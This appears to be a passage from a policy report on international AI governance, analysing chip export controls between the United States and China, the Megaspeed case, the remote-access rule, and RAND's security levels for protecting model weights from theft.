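The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear test had shown that civilian trade could help a state develop a bomb (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Its members' duty to demand safeguards comes from Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets a state supply nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only if international safeguards cover the material (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides the inspectors.

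Exports on the group's "trigger list" are subject to this requirement. At first, the safeguards had to cover only the exported goods and the facility that received them. Since 1992, as Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy explains, the recipient has had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities and materials. A supplier can therefore use a single sale to open a country's whole nuclear programme to inspection.

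Members also try not to undercut one another. When one refuses an export, it tells the others so that they can refuse the same buyer, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. China accepts these rules, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that after joining the group it changed its regulations to require safeguards on a recipient's whole programme. It also introduced "catch-all" controls, which let a government stop an unlisted export if its intended use is dangerous. This is the best evidence that rivals can keep controls together, though nuclear controls do not limit the arsenals of the United States, Russia or China.

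The Wassenaar Arrangement covers technologies that its members also use to compete with one another, and it has had more trouble. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that it has no inspectors, no power to enforce its rules and no procedure for expelling a member. The arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records updated entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, among other goods. But *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey of 2025, reports that Russia vetoed several additions to the lists and that a growing number of states adopted those controls on their own.

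After Russia blocked multilateral agreements on export controls, the European Commission moved in September 2025 to put advanced computing circuits and semiconductor manufacturing equipment on the European Union's own control list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The United States and its allies had already discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). A chip regime that included both the United States and China would face the same difficulty if it worked by consensus, because either could keep a new chip off the list to protect its sales, and no third state could overrule it.

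### Whether existing lists cover models

Chips are only one route to a dangerous model, so a control system might also try to cover software. In 2026, Kolja Brockmann examined for SIPRI whether existing export controls apply to AI algorithms, training data and trained models. He found that the international standards are open to interpretation and that many states are unsure how to apply them.

The lists are organised around goods, such as a weapon or a sensor with certain technical characteristics. They generally cover software "specially designed or modified" for one of those goods. They also cover technical information, which could include algorithms, data or a model, if it is "required" for the good to reach the performance named in the list. A basic learning algorithm usually fails this test because it has many other uses. A data set selected and labelled for a military task is more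 likely to meet it, as is a model trained on that data.

The control lists cover general-purpose models poorly, because developers do not design these models for one controlled product. Open-weight models have a further exemption, since the rules generally exclude software and information in the public domain. Catch-all controls can still apply if an exporter sends a model for use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. But these controls require somebody to know the buyer's purpose, and there is no buyer to check once a developer has published the weights.

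Enforcement is also hard because a model usually crosses a border as data, and the authorities may need audits and digital forensics to prove that it did. Some researchers may not realise they are exporters. Brockmann suggests that states publish guidance on what the legal terms mean for AI, say which uses should trigger controls, and add entries for sensitive technologies such as facial recognition. These steps would mostly help against military misuse and human rights abuses. They would do little to stop a third party from obtaining a capable general model, so shared controls would still depend mainly on chips.

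### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is a detailed proposal for an international chip regime modeled on the NPT. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for the most advanced AI development and monitor states' compliance. Parties would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any state the agency had not found compliant.

A state that joined would have to regulate its leading developers, follow the agency's safeguards and track its advanced chips. In return, it could import the chips in large numbers, and the agency would promote research, access to AI and the sharing of AI's benefits. A state that failed the test could apply again after changing its practices. Cullen O'Keefe, in a *Lawfare* commentary on AI, traces this kind of exchange to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, when the United States used its nuclear lead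 to promote peaceful uses of the technology while limiting its dangers.

Under the nuclear bargain, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, whereas a compliant state under Belfield's agreement could still buy chips and train advanced models. It would have to give up secrecy and accept oversight of how it used its chips. Continued access to chips and models should make the offer easier to accept, but it would also leave more states able to attempt a destabilising project if they later broke the rules.

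Belfield would build the system in four stages:

1. Companies report transfers of advanced chips to a registry. He thinks reports from NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start it.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, and auditors check a random sample of chips and sellers.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips themselves.
4. Suppliers withhold large quantities of chips from states outside the agency.

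Belfield expects the Secure Chips Agreement to exclude China at first. It would build on the existing American-led controls and use them as leverage. Distrust, Chinese objections to those controls and fear of Chinese espionage make an agency of American allies more likely. The agreement would therefore begin as a tool of one side. Belfield argues that it would still be less hostile to China than the controls of 2024, since China could regain access by proving that it met the safeguards. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, each power instead guards its own chips for its own reasons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that tracks chips and limits training runs. Rivals would share control from the start, but they would also have to accept limits on their own projects.

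### Shared controls and the five tests

Shared export controls are most effective at limiting the number of capable actors, which makes it more likely that rivals can stop every actor that is racing. This benefit is smaller if excluded groups can rent chips or run models that others have trained.

Joint export controls do less to make AI projects visible. A chip register could reveal that a company in a third country was collecting far more chips than its business needed, but rules about exports to third parties do not cover the projects that matter most to deterrence, which are in the United States and China. If each power also counted its own chips, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope China will, its government would know more about its own industry, but its rival would learn something only if the two exchanged counts.

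The controls would make AI projects easier to interrupt in third countries, but not in the two powers themselves. Suppliers could stop sending chips to a suspicious data centre in a third country without anyone having to sabotage it, although the chips it already had would keep working. If the two powers exchanged data-centre locations, each side could find targets more easily. That would support Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on the threat of sabotage, but it may also be why generals would refuse the exchange.

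A third party would also take longer to make a sudden dash for advanced AI, because it would have to gather tens of thousands of chips without a licence or steal them from several owners. The United States and China would face no comparable delay, because they could train with chips they already held.

Shared controls allow a red line to be set as a number. Both powers could announce, for example, that they would treat any undeclared stock of 10,000 advanced chips as a violation. They could recognise such a stock more easily than the moment when AI systems began to do research without human help. But they would have to lower the number as algorithms improved, and each reduction would bring more legitimate businesses under the rule.

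### Would excluded states build their own supply?

A regime run by two powers could look like a cartel. Critics have long complained that the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the NPT divide the world into states that may hold a dangerous technology and states that may not. Belfield expects similar resentment from large chip importers without effective AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He also acknowledges that controls encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and research into methods that need less compute.

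He replies that existing American controls already create these incentives. In September 2024, he judged that most assessments found relatively little smuggling, and that independent chip production was years if not decades away despite heavy investment. Several firms in the supply chain keep near-monopolies and high profits, which suggests that even rich competitors struggle to enter. A state that can buy chips by accepting inspection also has less reason to spend heavily on its own chip factories.

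This reply is more persuasive for an agreement among American allies than for one between the United States and China. Under an allied agreement, a state that the United States refuses may still be able to buy from China. If China also refuses, the controls are tighter, but the excluded state has a stronger reason to build its own industry and may find partners among other excluded states. The United States and China would also each be tempted to sell to these states in exchange for influence. A rule against undercutting each other's refusals, like the one nuclear suppliers have, would reduce that temptation only if each could see the other's sales.

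The replies about factories do not apply to better algorithms, which need no rare machines and can spread as ideas. If exclusion led researchers to train dangerous models on a few hundred unregulated chips, neither the register nor a satellite would be likely to reveal those models.

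## Export controls that one rival aims at the other

Most existing controls on AI chips are aimed at a rival. The United States refuses to sell China its best chips and presses allies to restrict exports of the equipment for making them. Controls shared by the two countries would cover the same chips, so the United States would be asking China to help guard a technology that it withholds from China.

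American chip rules apply to countries under US arms embargoes, a list that includes China as well as Iran and North Korea, two likely targets of a shared regime. To join such a regime, China would have to help deny chips to other countries while American law still denied them to China. A joint register would also be awkward for Beijing, because an honest Chinese entry would include any smuggled American chips. If Beijing left those chips out, Washington would have reason to doubt the rest of the entry.

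### The Cold War precedent

In 1949 the United States and its western European allies formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Japan joined a few years later. CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no inspectors. Its members agreed on lists of arms, nuclear goods and civilian technology with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. Any member could veto another's request for an exception for a particular sale.

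National governments enforced CoCom's export controls, sometimes badly. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers for making quieter submarine propellers, and the deal became public only in 1987. CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia, followed two years later.

The Soviet Union helped to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, so it worked with Washington to restrict nuclear exports while CoCom was denying it computers. A state can evidently cooperate with a rival that is trying to hold it back. But the Soviet Union enriched its own uranium, so it lost little by accepting the nuclear rules, and those rules didn't cover the Western computers it wanted. AI chips would be subject to both shared controls and controls aimed at a rival, and Chinese companies still want to buy them.

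### From the 2022 controls to licensed sales

The current American controls date from 7 October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the first rule covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making chips. The bureau tightened the controls in October 2023 to limit both the advanced chips China could buy and those it could make.

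In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, to its export controls. A memo from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, describes the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. These aims go well beyond keeping chips from terrorists.

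The outgoing Biden administration went further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is now two generations behind NVIDIA's newest line, but developers can still use it to train and run advanced models.

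A January 2026 rule put this decision into effect. Under it, the bureau would review such exports case by case instead of refusing them by default. The rule also covered AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, and exports could not reduce the supply of chips to those customers. Independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, and Chinese buyers had to follow compliance and screening procedures. The US government also collected a 25 per cent tariff on chips passing through the country.

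NVIDIA and AMD applied to sell 3.4 million chips. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports, citing congressional data, that the bureau approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford) reports that the e-commerce company Alibaba got permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought, while the internet company Tencent got all 150,000 it sought. Both companies are now on a Pentagon list of businesses accused of aiding China's military, though Alibaba's current listing came after the approvals.

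Few of these chips reached China. The head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By August, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had each received about 10,000, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026).

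Much of the obstruction came from Beijing. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China was admitting H200s order by order, and that most of each company's US-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to a Reuters report cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. NVIDIA earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

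### Rented chips and the Megaspeed case

A ban on shipping chips to China does not stop a Chinese company from using them elsewhere. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exporting chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly say whether the rule covered renting out the chips' computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of advanced AI chips, and many data centres there served Chinese customers.

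Renting and smuggling pose different problems for export controls, because an exporter or regulator can still find a chip that is rented out in Malaysia, whereas a smuggled chip disappears from the records. The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought many NVIDIA chips, concerns both. Megaspeed supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect that it also diverted chips to China.

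The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. NVIDIA put the company on its no-sell list the next month. American agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites, and the Justice Department took over the criminal inquiry. Singapore has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry. In November 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, but he returned to the post within two weeks.

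The case also exposed a dispute inside the American government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several departments had spent months urging Commerce to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies. Trump defended the delay, saying that acting earlier could have caused "a blow-up with China", according to Hindustan Times. An agency may therefore have evidence of a violation and still hold back for diplomatic reasons, which makes enforcement less predictable for both smugglers and Beijing.

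### The remote-access rule

On 16 November 2026, days after Huang's resignation, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on remote access that took effect three days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the text in detail.

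A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation.

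News organisations converted this limit into different numbers of chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s, while Voice of America gave roughly 330 advanced NVIDIA chips. Both can be right, because an H100 scores nearly 16,000 on this measure and a chip from the later Blackwell generation can score about 36,000, so it takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit.

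By the earlier estimate, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is therefore far below the scale of a leading training run, and it also restricts smaller experiments and the everyday running of models. This suits a policy of denying China compute, but a rule aimed only at destabilising projects could be looser.

Operators cannot avoid the limit simply by dividing a large system among several buildings, because the rule counts "linked" data centres that share resources or balance work as one. A Chinese customer might still rent small amounts of computing power at many unconnected sites. That could be enough to run copies of a finished model, but it would be a poor way to train a new one, since chips in a training run have to exchange results continually.

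The rule also requires exporters to keep records of the checks that a data centre makes on its customers, including who owns them, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. It covers services provided through an intermediary too. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre may need a new authorisation if it later starts serving restricted customers with chips it already has. Operators that already provide significant compute to such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt.

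The bureau now also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a licence requirement too, with an exception for preapproved entities. While tightening controls on chips, the same rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting model weights.

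The bureau also claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited the rentals, an interpretation that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The bureau's claim could discourage operators from being honest, because a licence application may document what the bureau regards as an earlier violation.

### New bills in Congress and China's counter-lever

Congress may soon make the controls harder to relax. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three bills to the annual defence bill. The package had not yet become law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

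One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules. It would also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips and report suspected diversion. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that the Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment for China. Like CoCom, today's controls depend on allies whose companies lose sales by taking part.

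China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the bureau released the remote-access rule. It said Washington had "abused export controls" and interfered in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). On 30 November, Beijing imposed export controls on certain advanced robots and their components, citing national security.

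China's stronger lever is minerals. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons, and produces nearly all the gallium that goes into some specialised chips. Beijing began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. In April 2025 it extended the licensing to seven rare earths, and some carmakers outside China had to pause production for lack of magnets. Beijing announced much wider controls that October, then suspended them after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea.

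The trade truce between the United States and China expires in January 2027, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. Mineral controls let Beijing respond to chip controls by imposing economic costs on the United States, a step well short of sabotaging an American data centre. Their effect on deterrence is less clear, because neither power has tied its trade measures to a red line for AI. If Beijing imposes a mineral embargo over tariffs, Washington learns nothing about which AI project would provoke an attack.

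### Does denial slow a race?

The first argument for denial is that it should lengthen the time China would need for a sudden dash, because a developer with fewer or slower chips can run fewer experiments and needs longer to train a model. The loss of chips seems to be hurting Chinese companies. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. The 3.4 million chips in the licence applications also point to large unmet demand.

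Measuring the delay is harder. Wildeford and Delaney saw a six-month gap between Chinese and American AI in 2025, three years after the controls began. The controls may have achieved little, or Chinese developers might have drawn level without them. The gap also does not show what a complete ban would do, because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad and probably obtained some illegally. The Indian Express describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models. These patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The patterns alone would not show whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them in another country.

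Belfield's reassurance about smuggling in 2024 now looks doubtful, but neither the Megaspeed inquiry nor the research on model weights provides a national total. Financial forecasts give a rough idea of how much compute Chinese companies might have been using abroad. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cut NVIDIA's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year. Licensed sales to China at October's quarterly rate would have brought in less than $10 billion a year. The forecast probably includes some lost sales to other customers in the affected countries, and NVIDIA expects unmet demand elsewhere to offset the loss. Even so, the comparison suggests that the overseas route was much bigger than the licensed one.

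Slowing China's AI development through export controls does not necessarily slow the overall race. American developers could use a longer lead to take more care over safety, but export controls do not require them to. They could equally use it to reach superintelligence before China can respond. A delay that affects only China is useful for AI deterrence if China is more likely to start a destabilising project, but much less useful if the United States is.

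### Does denial give Washington bargaining power?

A country could offer its rival access to chips in return for inspections or limits on training. The H200 sales came closest to testing this idea, but they gave Washington less leverage than the volume of applications had suggested, because the Chinese government would not let in most of the chips that Chinese companies wanted.

Chips may still be useful as a bargaining tool despite this episode. Washington offered an older product, took a quarter of the price and could withdraw permission at any time, while Chinese companies were renting newer chips in Southeast Asia. If the remote-access rule closes that route, an offer of Blackwell chips might be worth more to Beijing than the H200s were. But a statutory ban of the kind Congress is considering would prevent the president from making such an offer for at least 18 months.

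China also has bargaining power over the United States. Trump's explanation for the delay over Megaspeed suggests that fear of China's reaction had already weakened enforcement. Relaxing controls is a poor reward for good behaviour if Washington also relaxes them in response to threats, and Chinese officials may reasonably conclude that pressure works better than concessions.

### What denial may do to the weaker side

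Critics of denial argue that it could make China fear permanent inferiority. Chinese officials describe the controls in those terms. On 1 December the commerce ministry called the remote-access rule an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The American aims of 2024 support that reading. Fear of permanent inferiority would strengthen the motive for sabotage that Delaney describes.

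Beijing's conduct suggests less alarm. A government that expected a decisive American breakthrough within a year or two would have good reason to take every chip available, yet China left about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. It seems to have judged that building its own chip industry mattered more than having more computing power now. It may also have been counting on rented chips or doubting that Washington would keep supplying H200s, so the episode is only modest evidence against the critics. Beijing's reaction would be stronger evidence if Chinese companies lost their overseas access and the gap between American and Chinese models widened.

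The argument about hidden computing has more support. Chinese import limits and American export limits both push Chinese developers towards domestic chips, whose sales records would be held in China. James's article describes domestic chips as having cornered the Chinese market. American agencies can ask NVIDIA where it sent its products, as they did in the Megaspeed case, but they cannot demand the same records from Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips. Satellite images would still show large data centres, but the number and type of chips inside would be harder to establish.

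The November rule could increase or reduce what Washington knows about Chinese use of compute abroad, depending on how the bureau applies it. If the bureau grants licences to data centres that identify their Chinese customers, Washington will learn who uses a large amount of compute outside China. If it refuses nearly all licences, those customers will have to look for Chinese chips, smaller sites below the threshold or intermediaries that hide their customers' identities. Denying access conflicts with monitoring, because each refusal also removes a source of information.

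The last objection is that a state with few chips has less to lose from sabotage. China would risk less if the United States retaliated against Chinese data centres, so its threat to sabotage an American project would become more believable, as MAIM requires. But an American threat to sabotage a Chinese project would deter China less. Washington would also have given up a milder penalty, because it cannot threaten to cut off chips that it already withholds.

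The earlier model of deterrence shows how these effects might combine. Suppose China would gain 9 from a successful project and lose 9 from a stopped one, and expects to lose 3 from an American lead if it holds back. A chance of failure above 12/21, or about 57 per cent, deters it, so rivals who can stop 60 per cent of projects deter it. If denial raises the expected loss from an American lead to 9 and lowers the loss from being stopped to 5, the threshold rises to 18/23, or about 78 per cent, and the same rivals no longer deter China.

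Denial could restore deterrence by making the project likely to fail for lack of chips. For that to happen, the project's chance of success without interference would have to fall below about 54 per cent, assuming technical failure would be as damaging as sabotage. These values are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement over whether denial would, as its supporters expect, reduce China's chance of success by more than it increases China's willingness to gamble.

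For now, China has plenty to lose. Its companies train and run competitive models and serve hundreds of millions of people from their data centres. The objection would become serious only if controls reduced Chinese AI to a small programme with little left to lose, and the six-month gap of 2025 was far from that.

### Conditional access as a way between

The H200 rule combined denial with an offer of chips in return for safeguards, the same kind of exchange as in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. Beijing's reluctance is a reason to doubt any proposal that relies only on access to American chips to bring China into a joint regime.

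However, the United States wrote the rule without China, gave it no information about American chip stocks and did not assure it that the sales would continue. A reciprocal bargain could offer China chips for a fixed number of years in return for chip counts that each side could check, perhaps with an understanding that Beijing would not cut off minerals during the same period. Washington would then have to accept more Chinese computing power in exchange for knowing where it was. Hendrycks and colleagues' deterrence argument gives Washington some reason to accept this, but they also advise competing for chips, which is a reason to refuse.

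## Agreements to protect model weights and research secrets

Chip controls do little against a group that steals a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Information-security agreements would try to prevent such theft. (Russian and Chinese diplomats also use "information security" to cover control over online content.) These agreements could keep a model's weights, its training methods, or a project's existence and progress secret from terrorists, smaller states or the rival power.

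Stolen weights matter most to a group that could never train a model itself, because stealing them avoids nearly all the expense. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, while running the model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

Training methods are more useful to a rival that already has chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole methods two years ahead of its own could do the work of 80,000 chips with 10,000. It could also use those methods to improve every model it trained afterwards, whereas stealing weights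 would give it only one model. A terrorist group without a data centre could do little with most training methods. The exceptions are techniques for improving a finished model that need little compute, which a small team could apply to an already published model.

Terrorists gain little from knowing that a project exists, but a rival power needs to know, because deterrence fails if it does not learn of the project in time. The United States and China therefore share an interest in keeping dangerous weights from terrorists and smaller states, but not in helping each other hide projects. They are least likely to agree on whether each should be able to steal the other's weights.

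### Secure against terrorists, open to a superpower

Hendrycks and colleagues want protection against terrorists and disloyal employees but not against a superpower, partly because closing every route for espionage could take years. At most American AI companies, they add, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. In their view, a company that removed all these people would drive talent abroad and still have to move the remaining staff to an isolated site. They predict that these measures would harm American competitiveness, fail to stop the spying and raise the risk of escalation.

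According to the same paper, a state that wants to spy on most AI companies needs only an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone's software or in Slack, the workplace messaging service. Closing such routes protects a company's secrets from thieves but also cuts off a rival state's main source of information about the company's progress. This creates a risk of escalation, because the rival may then assume the worst. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want each side's superintelligence projects to stay "visible and vulnerable" to the other.

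The conflict is sharper for training methods than for weights. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a developer can slow theft by limiting how much data may leave the system that stores them. At one gigabyte a day, a thief would need more than five years to extract a two-terabyte model. This limit does not hide the project's size or purpose. But a training method may fit into a few sentences. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even the idea behind the transformer, the design most language models use, could leak through an overheard phone call.

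To protect ideas, a developer has to restrict the people who know them. For the higher levels of security, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel limits, reviews of publications and social media, rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, and a ban on remote work. They also list "canary traps", pieces of false information that reveal who leaked them. All of these measures would leave a foreign intelligence service with less information, and the false information might mislead it about how close a project was to success.

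An agreement could therefore demand strong protection for weights while leaving the rest of a project fairly open. Even this would weaken deterrence, because an intruder who cannot copy the weights probably cannot corrupt them either. The rival would have to rely more on attacking power supplies and cooling systems, which is more escalatory than secret tampering.

### Five levels of security

The protection needed "against terrorists" depends on what terrorists can do. RAND's scale for such protection has five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attacks it should withstand. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons.

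| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Size of the operation | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One skilled person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, insiders | Ten professionals for several months, with up to $1 million, or an employee with access | Central storage, software that hinders copying, monitoring for disloyal staff |
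| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists for a year, with up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists for several years, with up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Hendrycks and colleagues' target corresponds roughly to SL3, and it does not account for smaller states. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. In principle, that would pay for at least 40 operations of the size that SL4 is meant to stop, so North Korea could steal a model guarded at SL3.

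SL4 may suit deterrence better. It should keep out most intelligence agencies, including those of the leading powers in their routine work, but a superpower could still mount a top-priority operation. A project that seemed close to superintelligence would surely warrant one. However, the boundary is less exact than the table suggests. RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the upper two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others claimed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

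*Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that no developer publishes its security level. The speaker added that some laboratories still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail even SL2. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter analysis, puts the leading companies at about SL3 in 2026, but IAPS's *After Mythos* judges most of them vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states. If that is right, many fall short of SL3, which by definition includes stopping criminal syndicates.

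Recent incidents support the lower estimate, at least for access to models and for research secrets. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. In April 2026, according to the same newsletter, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor, on the day of the model's limited release. The report describes people using the model, not copying its weights, so the incident shows a weakness in controlling users and contractors more than in storage security.

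Company promises do not establish how secure model weights are. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an undated commentary, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect weights from states, and that Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4. Companies have since rewritten their safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says these "have weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. SL3 is therefore a plausible estimate for the best-protected developers, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

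### The case for keeping a rival out

The opposing view is that a developer should try to reach SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a rival could erase years of technological advantage and make the race worse by stealing weights. *After Mythos* calls for protection that matches the risk to national security. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls for a national effort to reach that level. Its author is one of the researchers behind RAND's scale.

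RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, that some of the work would take years, and that it would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since begun to turn the definition into requirements for data centres. This first version is far from a working system, but it shows that some security researchers do not accept that protection against a superpower is implausible.

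The case for these agreements rests partly on incentives. If China can steal a leading model for less than it would cost to train one, it has reason to spend more on spies. The American developer then loses the benefit of its lead and some of its freedom to slow down for safety tests, since any delay gives China time to catch up. Theft also creates a second copy of the weights, which terrorists could steal if the Chinese agency holding it guarded it poorly.

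Theft can nevertheless make deterrence easier. In the earlier example, a state gained 9 from a successful project and lost 9 from a stopped one, so any chance of failure above 50 per cent deterred it. Suppose a rival has an even chance of stealing the finished model, and theft would cut the state's gain to 3. The average gain from success falls to 6, so any chance of failure above 40 per cent now deters the state. A rival that might steal the model also has less reason to attack the project, as Hendrycks and Khoja's warning about preventive war implies.

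The benefit of protecting model weights depends on when they would be stolen. If the model can already automate AI research, the thief may use it to start a destabilising project of its own, leaving two projects to stop. The benefit also depends on how many chips the thief has, because a state with few chips could run only a small number of copies while the original developer ran a vast number. American chip controls therefore make stolen weights less valuable to China, but they make stolen research methods more valuable, since a state short of chips has the most to gain from using them efficiently.

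Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that developers might also discourage theft by announcing that their weights contain backdoors, hidden weaknesses that would expose anyone who ran a stolen copy. The announcement could be true or a bluff. A thief who could not tell which would hesitate to use the model in military systems, but might still use it for research on isolated computers.

The case for SL5 is strong if the main danger is a rival that catches up by theft, but weak if the main danger is a rival that attacks because it cannot see the other side's progress. If one power moved its leading project to SL5 within a few months, the other might interpret this as the start of a bid for dominance, as it would if it saw an underground data centre being dug. The long construction times that RAND expects would give some warning.

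### A red line for open-weight models

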